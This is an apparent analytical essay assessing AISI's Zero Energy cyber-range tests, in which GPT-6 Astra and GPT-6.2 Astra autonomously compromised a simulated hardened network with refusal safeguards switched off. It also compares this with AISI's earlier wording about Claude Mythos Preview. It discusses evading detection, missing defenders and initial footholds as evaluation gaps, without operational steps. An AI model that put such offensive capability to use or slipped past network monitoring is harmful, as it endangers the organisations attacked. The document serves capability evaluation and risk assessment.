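AISI ran a comparison of roughly this kind in the autumn of 2026. Its test used Zero Energy, a simulated office network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range (a practice network for attacks) to date. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not leave a weak route for the models to find.

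GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and a fault in the institute's infrastructure cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

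These results are unlikely to be luck. The same calculation that made twelve failures compatible with a success rate of up to 22 percent makes twelve successes hard to reconcile with a rate below about 78 percent. Sol's failures also show that the network wasn't open to every model.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, particularly the condition that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. But the test had several unusual features, and they don't all affect the case for the rating in the same way.

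AISI switched off the protections that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This doesn't weaken the claim that the threshold is met, because a filter can hide a capability without removing it, and the threshold exists to decide which safeguards a model needs. If testers left the safeguards on, a well-protected model would fall below the threshold because of its protections, and the developer could then argue that the model didn't need them.

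The missing safeguards do matter to the separate claim that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra this way. AISI says its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. In OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Public use also has layers of protection beyond these refusals. The capability still matters inside the company, where people may work with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company's framework requires safeguards even for internal use.

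The most serious reservation is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching the network and responding. A median of 15.4 hours is a long time for a model to go unnoticed. Thesis9's explanatory article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

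How far this weakens the claim depends on what "hardened" means, which the threshold doesn't define. Zero Energy qualifies if a hardened network is one whose owners have configured it carefully and had experts review the design, but not if the network must also have a security team on duty. In the second case, the results support only a lesser claim, which is still alarming because many real networks have good controls but no one monitoring them overnight.

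A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. This matters little for the claim that the models are dangerous, because attackers do obtain footholds by other means, and the set $R$ should include them.

The error matters more for OpenAI's wording, which asks for an *end-to-end* attack. An attacker that starts inside hasn't shown that it can break in from outside, so the error weakens the evidence for that part of the condition but not for the rest. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

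Sol failed even though it started with a foothold and faced no defenders, so its failure is better evidence of a limit than a failure from outside would have been. AISI acknowledges that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

AISI turned off internet access, which a real attacker would have, so the test was harder than a real attack in that respect. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra only from November 10 to 13, which left little time to look for better prompts or harnesses. This supports its advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

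Evidence other than Zero Energy also supports the rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier, mainly on evidence about the other condition. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

Irregular, a security company that tested the same model with OpenAI, is more reserved in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, called Elite, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

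This doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, since a failure in one set-up doesn't cancel a success in another. The targets may also have differed in difficulty, as Irregular doesn't say what "fully" adds to "hardened". Irregular's results do make it less clear that Astra meets the first condition's requirement of success in *many* hardened systems. A browser and an operating system are only two, though both are very widely used. The evidence is strong that Astra can succeed in some hardened systems, but weaker on how widely it can do so. Zero Energy is strong evidence for the other condition, though it leaves a gap on initial access and had no active defenders. Either condition is enough, and wrongly rating the model too low would do much more harm than rating it too high, so OpenAI was right to apply the Critical safeguards.

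### How AISI worded its claim in April

AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview eight months earlier very carefully made a smaller claim from weaker results. The range was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

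AISI concluded from this that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone had already gained access to the network. It added that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. So the institute couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

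Three successes in ten are good evidence for this claim, because attackers with the same success rate and five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of getting in. They would be poor evidence of reliability. "At least" makes the result a lower bound, so the claim stays true if a better harness appears. The description of the target keeps readers from applying the result to a bank. The proviso about access makes explicit, as a condition of the claim, the kind of head start that Zero Energy's models got by accident.

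The December results could be stated in the same form: with its safeguards off and a foothold in the network, GPT-6.2 Astra is at least capable of compromising a small, hardened company network that nobody is monitoring. This is harder to quote than the label "Critical", but a company's head of security could act on it by hiring someone to monitor the network at night.
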